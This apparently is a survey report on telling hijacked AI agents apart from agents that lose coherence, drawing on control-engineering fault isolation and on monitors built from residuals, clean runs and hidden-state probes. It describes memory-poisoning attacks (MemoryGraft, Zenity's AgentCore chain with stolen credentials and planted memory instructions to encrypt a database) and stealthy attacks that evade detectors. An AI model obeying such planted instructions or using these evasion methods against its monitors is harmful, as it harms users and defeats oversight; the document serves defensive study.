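A second sign is a sudden change of behaviour just after an input. In a full hijack, the agent does its job until it reads the planted text, and everything after that serves the attacker. Delayed execution lacks this sign, because the agent takes at least one normal step between reading the text and doing harm. The gap is short in *AgentDrift*, where no run has more than 11 steps, but it could be longer elsewhere, and some attacks are slow by design. An altered argument can also take effect immediately without a visible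 break, because the agent keeps calling the expected tools.

Coherence loss can also begin suddenly, just after a compaction, so it helps to check what came before the change. A tool result containing a new demand suggests a hijack, while a new summary that omits a rule suggests coherence loss. This is an inference from separate studies, and timing alone is weaker evidence than a test that removes the suspect text and checks whether the agent still takes the action.

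The third sign is a series of purposeful steps towards a goal that the user didn't set. Full hijacks in *AgentDrift* contain up to eight hijacked steps, most often three, which together can reveal the attacker's goal. A delayed execution has exactly one hijacked step and a partial hijack has one or two, so a single odd payment among normal steps could be a slip. When the agent recovers from a partial hijack, its reasoning gives another clue by identifying what was wrong. But the instructions to the Llama model required that explanation, so it isn't evidence that real agents would give one. Returning to the task also doesn't undo what the agent did during the hijacked steps, such as making a payment.

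A better classifier could presumably use the order of the steps, but a high score on *AgentDrift* would need careful checking. Because of how the generation jobs were run, most of the invented users and companies in four of the five areas appear in only one type of trajectory. A lookup that ignored the agent's actions and recognized only the invented user and company separated attacks from everything else with 86.1% accuracy, while the surface classifier's accuracy works out at about 73%. The planted texts are also repetitive, and 28.9% of them name the same fictitious audit domain.

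The collection is even less useful for telling hijacks from coherence loss. Its runs have at most 11 steps, which is too short for the gradual failures seen in long runs, and its ordinary trajectories all show an agent completing its task. A detector trained on this collection would have no examples of an agent that went wrong on its own.

### Hijacks that persist in memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory, a store of notes or past work that a program adds to the context of later runs. An attack that gets into this store can outlast the run where it began. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of four kinds of attack on agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July.

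In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked an agent that learns from its own successes. After completing a task, the agent saves the request and the steps it took. When a new request arrives, the agent searches these saved records twice, once for shared words and once for similar meaning, and puts the best matches from both searches into its context as examples. It doesn't record where an example came from.

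The attacker poisons the agent's memory store indirectly, by supplying an ordinary-looking document that contains code, such as a software project's README file. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store of both harmless and poisoned examples and saves it where later sessions will use it. Each poisoned example shows a common job done unsafely, such as skipping the checks on a dataset or uploading the results to an outside server, with a note claiming that the procedure is validated and safe. When the agent later receives a similar job, possibly from a different user, it retrieves the poisoned example and copies it, even though nobody has attacked the new run.

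Srivastava and He tested this on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running GPT-4o. A small number of poisoned records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for harmless requests. An agent can retrieve a bad example without following it, so this share measures the attacker's opportunity more than the harm. They also report that the agent adopted unsafe habits such as skipping tests. The attack assumes that the agent will run code from an untrusted document, and an attacker who can get such code run could do plenty of damage without poisoning the agent's memory.

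The compromise reportedly lasts until someone purges the memory, which could be hard because of how the agent saves examples. If the agent copies a poisoned example and the task counts as a success, it saves the new run as another example. Deleting only the attacker's records would leave these agent-written copies in place.

A run poisoned this way has no sudden change in behavior, because the attacker's bad example is in the context before the first step. If the example teaches the agent to skip a check, there is no unfamiliar destination either. The agent imitates the examples in its context, much as models did when they took over a trading run that had already drifted, but in this case an attacker wrote the examples.

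In October 2026 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed a demonstration on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial platform that runs customers' agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Zenity described a chain of flaws through which one prompt could take over every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the steps.

The attack began with a chat message rather than planted text, so it was a hijack but not an indirect prompt injection. The researchers built a simple agent and asked it to fetch its temporary credentials from the platform and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The credentials also worked outside the platform, and their default permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the region. A developer might never have chosen those permissions, because a starter toolkit for AgentCore sets up an agent's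 permissions automatically at launch, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

With the credentials, the researchers could download other agents' source code, read private conversations and write to the agents' long-term memories. They planted entries telling the agents, before every answer, to check an address the researchers controlled and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expired after some hours, but the entries remained.

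Zenity had reported the access to credentials in December 2025 and the broad permissions in January 2026. AWS made the credentials harder to reach in February and narrowed the default permissions sometime between late June and late September. According to Cornelißen, AWS does not consider this a vulnerability, and its spokesperson referred to "expected and documented behavior".

An investigator would have trouble tracing this attack from an agent's trajectory. The researchers used stolen credentials to write to the memories from outside, so the write would not appear in any victim's run. The trajectory would show an agent consulting an unfamiliar address before each answer, starting with the first, and nothing in the user's messages would explain why. The explanation would be in the memory, next to entries the agent had saved itself.

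In an earlier demonstration on AgentCore, described in Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, the attacker ran a malicious tool server and planted instructions in a tool's description and responses. An instruction in one response, to encrypt whatever the agent wrote to the company's customer database, ended up in the agent's long-term memory. Zenity reports that the agent then carried out this destructive action on every interaction. The encrypted records stay in the company's database, so this part of the attack sends nothing to an outside destination that a monitor could detect. Staff who found unreadable records could reasonably suspect a broken database first.

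## Residuals and fault isolation in control engineering

Water networks, power grids and chemical plants can also malfunction either because a part breaks or because someone tampers with them. Control engineers have diagnosed broken parts for decades, and more recently they have tried to distinguish faults from attacks. They call the machinery they control the "plant". Sensors send measurements of the plant to a controller, which sends commands to actuators such as valves and motors. To find a problem, engineers compare the measurements with the predictions of a model of the plant.

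### Residuals and thresholds

In a water tank with a pump and a level sensor, a model can use the pump's flow to predict the water level. The residual is r = y − ŷ, where y is the level the sensor reports and ŷ is the predicted level. A leak lowers the real level without changing the prediction, so the residual moves away from zero. The model only has to describe normal operation. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, trained networks on simulated data from two healthy tanks, and the residuals responded to a leak and a clogged pipe that were not in the training data.

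In practice a residual is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so an engineer has to choose an alarm threshold. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the case where healthy residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero. A threshold of 2.576 standard deviations then gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the threshold is about 5 cm, and a level that is 8 cm too low sets off the alarm. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, the threshold is about 13 cm and the same leak goes unnoticed.

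Noise and model error should be handled differently. Mohammadi and colleagues train several networks on the same data, and each network predicts both a value and how much that value should vary. If the predicted variation is large, the measurements are noisy and the system widens the threshold. If the networks' predictions disagree, the plant is probably in conditions that the training data didn't cover, so the system discards the residual as an unreliable sign of a fault.

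Noise also limits how small a fault engineers can detect. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, estimates the smallest detectable fault by dividing the size of the noise by the fault-to-noise gap. This gap is the residual's response to its least visible fault divided by its response to noise. Doubling the gap halves the smallest detectable fault.

A false alarm can also mislead engineers who are looking for the cause of a fault. As Mohammadi and colleagues explain, engineers use an alarm to rule out every explanation that could not have triggered it, so a false alarm can lead them to rule out the correct one. The risk grows with the number of residuals. If seven independent residuals each give a false alarm 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is giving a false alarm at any given moment is about 7%.

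### Signature tables

One residual can show that something is wrong, but engineers usually need several to find the cause. They choose which measurements and equations go into each prediction so that its residual responds to some faults but not others. Residuals designed this way are called structured residuals.

Ng, Frisk and Krysander (2020), in *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation*, work through a small example. A command u drives a quantity x₁, which in turn drives a quantity x₂:

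dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u + f_u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Here f_u is an actuator fault, an unwanted input added to the command. The two sensor readings are y₁ = x₁ + f₁ and y₂ = x₂ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are sensor faults. Residual r₁ compares y₁ with a prediction made from the command, and r₂ does the same for y₂. Residual r₃ compares y₂ with a prediction made from y₁ instead of the command. An actuator fault changes x₁ itself, and y₁ correctly reflects that change, so the prediction of y₂ stays accurate and r₃ stays at zero. The signature table shows a 1 where a residual responds to a fault and a 0 where it doesn't.

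| Residual | Sensor fault f₁ | Sensor fault f₂ | Actuator fault f_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An engineer reads the table by column. Alarms on r₁ and r₃ point to f₁, alarms on r₂ and r₃ point to f₂, and alarms on r₁ and r₂ point to the actuator.

The three columns would still differ without r₃, but the diagnosis would be less certain. An alarm on r₁ alone would fit a fault in the first sensor, but it would also fit an actuator fault too weak to push r₂ over its threshold. Engineers therefore call one fault isolable from another only if some residual responds to the first and not to the second, which is a stricter test than whether their columns differ. If two causes have identical columns, neither is isolable from the other, because any pattern of alarms that fits one also fits the other. Lowering the thresholds doesn't help, so the engineer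 needs a new residual that responds to only one of them.

Ng and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated car engine with seven sensors, seven residuals and 11 possible faults. Three pairs of faults had identical columns. In one pair, an air leak behind the air filter and a fault in the filter's flow sensor each triggered only the air-flow residual. The throttle fault triggered none of the seven residuals, so it went undetected.

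Combining the engine's existing sensor measurements in different ways gave 441 candidate residuals, and an algorithm selected 14. Two of these respond to the flow sensor's fault but not to the leak, so if either responds, the engineer can rule out the leak as the only fault. But every residual in the table that responds to the leak also responds to the sensor fault, so the engineer can't use any of them to rule out a weak sensor fault as the only fault.

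Jung's tank experiment shows why the absence of an alarm is weak evidence. When one tank leaked, two of the seven residuals clearly changed, which narrowed the fault to the tank's water balance or its outflow sensor. A third residual should also have responded, which would have ruled out the sensor, but it barely changed, perhaps because its model was too inaccurate. An engineer who required the residuals to match a column of the table exactly would have found no match.

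Simultaneous faults are even harder to isolate. In the small example, any two of the three faults can trigger all three residuals, so the engineer learns that there is more than one fault but not which ones. Varga's condition for isolating every possible combination requires at least as many measurements as faults and independent disturbances combined. The example has three faults and two measurements, so no set of linear residuals can isolate every combination.

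In a signature table, the invoice agent's list of approved accounts would be a single row with a 1 under each of the forged email, the bad summary and the corrupted record, so it can't distinguish between these faults.

### Separating a fault from an attack by its direction

Ng and colleagues' table contains only faults, but an attack can have a column too if engineers know how it acts on the plant. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, use this idea for attacks on the commands that a controller sends to its actuators. They describe the plant with the equation

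dx/dt = Ax + Bu + η

where x is the plant's state, such as its temperatures and pressures, and u is the command. The matrix A describes how the plant changes on its own, and B describes how commands push it. The unknown input η is any push that the commands don't explain.

An attacker who adds α to the command pushes the plant through its actuators, so η = Bα. A physical fault of size f pushes it in a direction given by another matrix, E, so η = Ef. Engineers can find E in advance by listing how each part can fail and what each failure does. The range of B is the set of pushes an attack can produce, and the range of E is the set a fault can produce.

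To estimate η, Roy and Dey run a copy of the plant's equations next to the real plant and keep correcting the copy towards the measured state. Once the copy tracks the plant, the average correction equals η. The estimate is never perfect and rarely falls in either range, so they define a metric M, the estimate's distance from the range of B minus its distance from the range of E. If M is positive, the estimate is closer to the possible faults and they diagnose a fault. If M is negative, they diagnose an attack, and if M is zero, they can't tell.

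The plant in the paper's example has two state variables, with B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). The range of B is the attack line and the range of E is the fault line, both through the origin. A point (a, b) is |2a − 3b|/√13 from the attack line and |5a − 2b|/√29 from the fault line. A fault of size 1 gives η = (2, 5), which lies on the fault line and is 11/√13, or about 3.05, from the attack line, so M is about +3.05. An attack of size 1 gives η = (3, 2), which lies on the attack line and is 11/√29, or about 2.04, from the fault line, so M is about −2.04.

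Roy and Dey assume that a fault and an attack never happen at the same time, and they don't test a combination. The last row of the table below is therefore a new calculation that applies their formula to the same fault and the same attack occurring together.

| Cause | η | Distance from attack line | Distance from fault line | M | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | Fault |
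| Attack | (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| Both | (5, 7) | 3.05 | 2.04 | +1.01 | Fault |

The metric labels the combination a fault even though an attack is also under way. In this example, M depends only on which of the two pushes is longer, and the fault's push has a length of 5.39 compared with 3.61 for the attack's. If the attack were about 1.5 times as strong, the label would change and M would hide the fault instead.

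The two distances show which causes are present if the engineer keeps them separate. The distance from the attack line responds only to the fault, and the distance from the fault line responds only to the attack, so they work as a pair of structured residuals. When both exceed their thresholds, both causes are present. Subtracting one distance from the other loses this information, and a repair crew could then fix the fault but leave the attacker in control of the commands.

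Even without a combination, the label takes time to become reliable. In Roy and Dey's simulated fault, M was zero or negative for the first 0.2 seconds because the estimate of η was still settling. An operator who acted on a negative value would have mistaken the fault for an attack.

### Attacks that imitate faults

An attacker who knows the plant may try to make an attack look like a fault. To imitate a fault exactly, the attacker must find a command α for which Bα = Ef, which means the same push lies in the ranges of both B and E. In the example, the two lines meet only at the origin, where the push is zero, so exact imitation is impossible.

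Roy and Dey give a formula for the imitating attack, α = B†Ef, where B† is a generalized inverse of B. The formula always gives a value for α, but the attack imitates the fault exactly only if the fault's push lies in the range of B. In their example, a fault of size 1 has a push of (2, 5). The formula gives an α of about 1.23 and a push of (3.69, 2.46), which is far from the fault's. The metric M is about −2.51, so it still correctly labels this input an attack.

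Attacks are harder to tell from faults when the two lines are close together. In the example they are about 35 degrees apart. If they were 3 degrees apart, a fault with the same length of push would have an M of only about 0.28, and a small error in estimating η could change the label. More actuators also help the attacker. If this plant had a second actuator that pushed in a different direction, the range of B would cover the whole plane and an attacker could imitate any fault. Even with one actuator, a fault in that actuator can look like an attack, because a valve that opens too far and a false command to open it further push the plant in the same direction.

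Attackers can also make one attack look like another. *Koopman Operator-based Detection-Isolation of Cyberattack* (2024), a study of electric vehicle charging, describes false sensor readings that match the readings produced by an attack on an actuator. An engineer who has only the measurements can't tell the two attacks apart.

### Attacks that leave no residual

An attacker may be able to avoid triggering any residual. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves when this is possible for plants described by linear equations. An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced exactly the same measurements in some normal state with no attack. Such measurements agree with the model, so the residual stays at zero.

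A covert attack stays undetected by changing the commands and the measurements together. For example, an attacker who lowers the water level in a tank by 3 cm also adds 3 cm to every reading of that level. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and sends them again while doing damage. A zero-dynamics attack needs no false readings because its effect on the plant doesn't show up in the sensor measurements. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an undetectable attack that steals water from a reservoir in a simulated city water network.

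The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the plant's equations and its full state at all times, which is more than most real attackers would know. Under that assumption, even a secret test signal doesn't help. In a linear plant, the response to the test signal adds to the response to everything else, so the signal changes the measurements by the same amount whether or not there is an attack. A test signal can still catch a replay attack, because old recordings don't contain the response to a new signal. Noise doesn't prevent undetectable attacks either, and it makes small changes easier to hide.

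The same reasoning limits isolation. If two different causes produce the same measurements, the difference between the causes produces no measurement. Pasqualetti and colleagues use this to reduce the problem of distinguishing two attacks to the problem of detecting a larger one. Their equations represent both component failures and attacks as unknown inputs and contain no term for intent.

*The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains why residuals designed to detect faults are poor at finding attackers. The paper shows that an attack on the network between the controller and the plant has the same effect on the plant as changing the operator's target. The plant still follows its own equations, but towards a different target. A hijacked agent that coherently pursues the attacker's goal looks similar,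 though this is only an analogy.

### Comparing both ends of the network

Covert attacks work because the defender sees only the commands the controller sends and the measurements it receives. A computer at the plant can also read the commands as they arrive and the measurements before they enter the network. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, put filters at both ends, each estimating the plant's state from the signals at its end. A stuck valve affects both estimates in the same way, so they still match, but they differ if someone changes a signal in transit.

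Taheri and colleagues use this difference and further measurements at the plant to build four residuals, one each for actuator attacks, sensor attacks, actuator faults and sensor faults. Each residual is unaffected by the other three causes. They set the threshold for the attack residuals at 3.3 after simulating 100 runs without attacks or faults, following their rule of using the largest value that the residual reaches in such runs. They then simulated a covert attack from the start, an actuator fault after 5 seconds and a sensor fault after 10, a situation that Roy and Dey's assumption excludes. They could identify each one from the residuals. An earlier method that they tested for comparison misclassified a simple actuator fault as an attack.

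Taheri and colleagues' method allows for an attacker who knows the whole design and tampers with some of the channels between the two filters, but not all of them. In the simulations, the attacker controlled two of the four channels. The design must also satisfy certain mathematical conditions. When they deliberately broke one, an attacker could cancel the attack's effect on the residual and go unnoticed.

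*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement with two detectors. The one at the controller compares arriving measurements with a model of the plant, and the one at the plant compares arriving commands with a model of the controller. If a pipe clogs, the plant no longer matches its model but the controller still follows its rules, so only the detector at the controller goes off. In a covert attack, the measurements reaching the controller match the model of the plant, but the commands reaching the plant are not the ones its true measurements would have produced. The detector at the plant can therefore find the attack without encryption or secret signals. Xue and colleagues argue that satisfying both models at once is difficult, though not impossible, for an attacker.

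Both methods use the location of a change as a proxy for intent. They would therefore classify a valve jammed by hand by a saboteur as a fault, and an accidentally corrupted network message as an attack. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) adds computer logs to the physical measurements, because measurements alone often can't distinguish faults from attacks.

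### Isolation in a simulated oilfield

The proofs show what is possible with a good model, but not how often a diagnosis would be right under messier conditions. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tested this on a simulated group of four oil wells with 15 instruments. A failing instrument, heat or dust, or an attacker could distort the readings. Normal operation included changes that a crude detector would flag, such as short shutdowns.

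Aljumaily and colleagues calculated 12 residuals from physical relationships, for example that the flow from the four wells should add up to the total. They then trained a classifier on labeled examples to recognize each cause. They evaluated it with macro-F1, which is 1 if a classifier finds every case of each cause without any false labels. It scored 0.82 on periods when the effect of the problem was large enough to see. When they gave the classifier only the raw readings, without any model of the wells, the score fell to about 0.58.

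The classifier detected every attack at the main site, with a median delay of 1.7 hours. But when the alarm went off, it gave the right cause for only 42% of attacks, compared with 74% of the instrument faults it detected. Six hours later it was right about 73% of attacks and 79% of faults. Attacks often looked like faults at first, and more readings helped tell them apart. Any classifier would still confuse some of them, because the simulator made some attacks on single sensors statistically similar to faults.

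The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the model and changed seven sensor readings together to keep the physical residuals near zero. The classifier detected a problem in 45% of these attacks but almost never classified it as an attack. An operator would miss most of these attacks and probably attribute the rest to faulty instruments or the weather.

Without refitting, the model also performed poorly at a new site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. The system scored 0.15 and gave 0.55 false alarms a day, 11 times the target. Refitting the model to 60 normal runs from that site raised the score to 0.83. All the sites came from the same simulator, so moving between real oilfields would probably be harder.

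### What an agent lacks

Computing a residual requires a prediction. A plant's equations of motion provide one, but nobody has equations that predict an agent's next tool call. After a failed test, a coding agent could sensibly reread its code, run the test again or search the documentation, so a difference from the predicted action doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong. A second copy of the model could make the prediction, but if it received the same context, including a forged email requesting a payment, it might accept the email too. It would then predict the same wrong payment that the agent makes, and the residual would be zero.

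Engineers also know in advance, at least roughly, how faults and attacks push a plant. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) covers how to measure the size of a fault, but even there the engineer must already know whether the fault appears suddenly or grows steadily. An agent has no fixed list of directions like the columns of B and E, because an attacker can plant text requesting anything the agent's tools allow. For a monitor that checks only the payments, the forged email and the corrupted record would have identical columns in a signature table. Comparing both ends of the network wouldn't separate them either, because the forged email arrives exactly as the attacker sent it.

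Finally, the thresholds depend on noise staying roughly the same from one healthy run to the next, but an agent's normal variation depends on its task, its model and how long it has been running. Mittal's agents became less accurate as their runs went on, so a threshold set on early steps would probably give too many alarms later. A company could refit the threshold for each kind of task, as Aljumaily and colleagues refitted their model for the new site. That took 60 normal runs, and an agent that gets a different kind of task every day may never have that many normal runs of any one kind.

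## Comparing an agent's record with expected behaviour

No equations predict an agent's next tool call, so a monitor needs another reference for expected behaviour. One option is a plan that a program makes before the agent reads any untrusted content, as in the CaMeL defence. Any call that isn't in the plan is then a residual, meaning a departure from expected behaviour. The plan sits outside the agent's context, so compaction can't shorten it. But comparing calls with the plan won't reveal a substituted account number, and an extra call looks the same whether an attacker asked for it or the agent forgot its task.

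The other options are the set of all acceptable trajectories, a clean run of the same task, and statistics from earlier healthy runs.

### Drift onset

A single recorded run makes a poor reference because a task can usually be done correctly in more than one way. The invoice agent, for example, can open the invoice and the approved list in either order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can produce different acceptable responses, and a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody changed the agent.

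*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, by El Hamraoui and colleagues, compares the agent's trajectory with G(T), the set of all acceptable trajectories for task T. Two trajectories match if they differ only in the order of independent reads or in the calls they use to reach the same final state. Drift begins at step d, called the drift onset, if some trajectory in G(T) matches everything the agent did before d but none matches what it did from d onward.

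The invoice agent's record up to step 139 still fits some run in which it pays every bill correctly. At step 140 the agent pays an unlisted account, which fits no such run, so d is 140. Taken literally, the two conditions can also hold at step 100, because the record from step 100 onward includes that payment and so can also fail to match any acceptable trajectory. The onset therefore has to be the last step that meets both conditions.

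The onset can come well after the cause. Opening the supplier's email was part of the agent's job, so the step that brought in the attacker's text matches an acceptable trajectory. Compaction isn't one of the agent's actions. An investigator who has found the onset should therefore check what entered or left the context before it. The definition can't be used to tell which kind of failure took place, and El Hamraoui and colleagues use the word "drift" both for an agent that follows a malicious instruction and for one that stretches a vague goal on its own.

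Nobody can write out G(T) for an open-ended task. In practice, benchmarks measure whether the whole run succeeded, and El Hamraoui and colleagues' method needs an outside detector to suggest where the drift began. Their method also assumes that every step after that point is off task, although they point out that a drifting agent can return to acceptable steps for a while. This happens in the partial hijacks in *AgentDrift*.

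### A clean run of the same task

A clean run is a narrower reference, but a company can record one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how much it helps. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five systems in which several agents work together, for example to write a book or screen job candidates. They ran each system on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten operational faults. This gave 275 traces, which are detailed logs of the timing and content of each call. The same model ran every agent, with its randomness turned off, so that differences between a faulty run and the clean run on the same input would come from the fault.

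Language models had to name the fault from a single trace with the fault labels removed. Four local models with up to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the fault in 13.6 to 19.2% of the faulty cases, and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 24.8%. Guessing would be right in about 9%. DeepSeek-v4-pro correctly named both the fault and the component responsible in 22% of the cases where a component could be named.

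Some faults were easy to identify because the trace contained an explicit error. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the correct fault among its top three guesses for 24 of 25 tool failures but only 2 of 25 loops, even though the log it received included a count of identical calls. A short program that flagged three identical calls would probably have done better on loops, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors to future work.

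Three of the local models then received the matching clean run as well. The share of cases with the right fault among the top three guesses rose by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and the largest model gained most. That model's recall (the share of cases it caught) rose by 55 points for context overflow and 35 points for slow tools. Context overflow here means that a tool returned far too much text, not that the agent lost an instruction. The excess text is obvious next to a normal result.

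The clean run didn't help with bypassed guardrails. In the faulty runs, a guardrail, which is a check that should block forbidden requests, wrongly let one through. The clean run's log also showed "pass", so the two records looked alike. Recall of corrupted tool output fell by 5 to 15 points. This is a problem for the invoice agent, because its corrupted record is the same kind of fault. The wrong account number would look as plausible as the right one, so a reader with both records would still need to know which to believe.

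AgentChaosBench contains no prompt injections and no coherence loss that arises without a fault in the agent's surroundings, so its scores apply only to the third invoice history. A clean run might expose a hijack more easily because it would lack the attacker's extra call, but this is an inference. To produce that run, someone would also have to leave out the attacker's input before knowing which input it was.

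### Statistics from healthy runs

Most companies have no clean run of the current task, but they may have records of earlier tasks that went well. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses such records to build a residual much like those in control engineering. At each step, a small network predicts measurements of the next step, including a numerical summary of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and which tool the agent calls. The residual is the prediction error, scaled by the normal error in healthy runs.

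Slow drift may never cause one large error, so Dubey adds up small ones in a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the standardized residual at step t, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If z_t stays at 0.8 and κ is 0.5, the score rises by 0.3 per step and reaches 3 after ten steps, although no single step stands out. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of healthy runs.

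Dubey deliberately caused failures in nine sets of runs with real tools and tested the monitor on them. It caught 48 to 100% of loops. In four of the five sets that included goal drift, it caught 66 to 86% of the drift. It caught at most 20% of the cases in which the agent had received a wrong document. Like the corrupted record, a wrong document can leave the agent's behaviour looking normal.

Two results count against the method. Dubey measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy run, where guessing gives 0.5. On failures that nobody had caused deliberately, the monitors scored between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to rank healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones. The reference also depended heavily on the model. A monitor fitted to Qwen2.5-7B flagged 75% of healthy runs when Llama 3.1 8B did matched tasks with the same tools.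 Refitting it to Llama's own healthy runs raised AUROC from 0.527 to 0.885.

Where an exact rule was available, it did better than the statistical monitor. Dubey wrote a program that checks the total an agent reports by recalculating it from the tool results the agent received. The program caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. The invoice agent's approved list is also an exact rule.

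### Finding the decisive step

Other researchers start with a run that has already failed and try to identify which step was responsible. Who&When, a collection of failed runs published in 2025, made this a standard test. A step is a decisive error if correcting its action and rerunning the system from there would make the run succeed, and the correct answer is the earliest such step. Dubey notes that the best accuracy in the original study at identifying this step was only 14.2%.

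Several groups have improved on this. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a network on a model's internal states. *FALAT* (2026) describes a search that works backwards from each step to the earlier steps it depends on. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models. They report that the automatically generated runs in Who&When average 9 steps and the hand-crafted ones 29.

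| Method | Correct step, generated runs | Correct step, hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, from Jin and colleagues | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Best model asked directly, from Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The ranking isn't reliable, because the groups used different parts of the collection. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are also consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one more correct answer on the 28 hand-crafted runs would add 3.6 points. The results still support the rougher conclusion that the best methods now find the step about half the time in short runs and about a third of the time in longer ones.

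A much higher figure comes from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then insert an error, so they know which step caused the failure. Jin and colleagues' method found that step 91.4% of the time, but only after training on other runs from the same collection. Those runs average just 7.5 steps, and picking a step at random was right 25.7% of the time.

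Some scores reflect the test more than the method. In one set of customer-service runs described in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always picking the last step as the failure was right 96% of the time, because the labelled failure was often the point where the agent gave up. In other cases, a later step affected by an earlier mistake can look more faulty than the step where the mistake occurred, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes.

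The cause of a failure is harder to find in a longer log. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with a median log size of 286,000 tokens. They let Claude Opus 4.8 choose which parts of each log to open, and it tended to settle early on a plausible explanation. Its F1 score for naming the cause (1 is perfect) was 0.471 after one turn. The score rose to 0.608 after the researchers prompted it three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not read. Just asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. The extra searching made no difference on the largest third of the logs. On short logs it sometimes made the answers worse, probably because the model had already read nearly everything and treated the prompts as pressure to change its mind.

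Finding the decisive step does not establish the cause. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's own actions as candidates, so neither the forged email nor the bad summary could be the decisive step. In the invoice case, it could well be the payment at step 140 in all three histories. Analysts can also reasonably disagree about which step was decisive, for example if the agent could have avoided the payment by checking the supplier's email with a colleague earlier.

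### Residuals inside the model

The numbers a model computes internally, called activations, can also serve as measurements. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded a model's activations after it had read a user's question, and again after it had read search results that might contain planted instructions. They subtracted the first set, the reference, from the second, and the residual gave a strong signal of planted instructions. They called the change "task drift", but they studied only prompt injection in a single exchange, so their results give little evidence of how the method would work on an agent that loses its task over a hundred steps.

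Later work, including *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, applied probes to agents that take several steps. Such probes can score very well by picking up on differences other than the injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined a common test that compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked run. Those moments also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. In familiar applications, a simple classifier given only position and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for ordinary probes.

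Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. In familiar applications, ordinary probes typically flagged 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In new applications, the probes trained on this data still had low false-alarm rates, but they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probes.

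In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had raised the same concern about an agent that works from screenshots. They also noted that their labels record whether an attack was present, not whether it worked.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* reports the reverse experiment, in which probes trained to detect wrong tool calls in ordinary runs were tested under attack. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.70 both in ordinary runs and under prompt injection. It fell to 0.43 in another attack condition, called system override, where a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its tool call scored 0.76. The probe is trained only to detect whether a call is wrong, so even a better probe would respond to both hijacked and confused agents.

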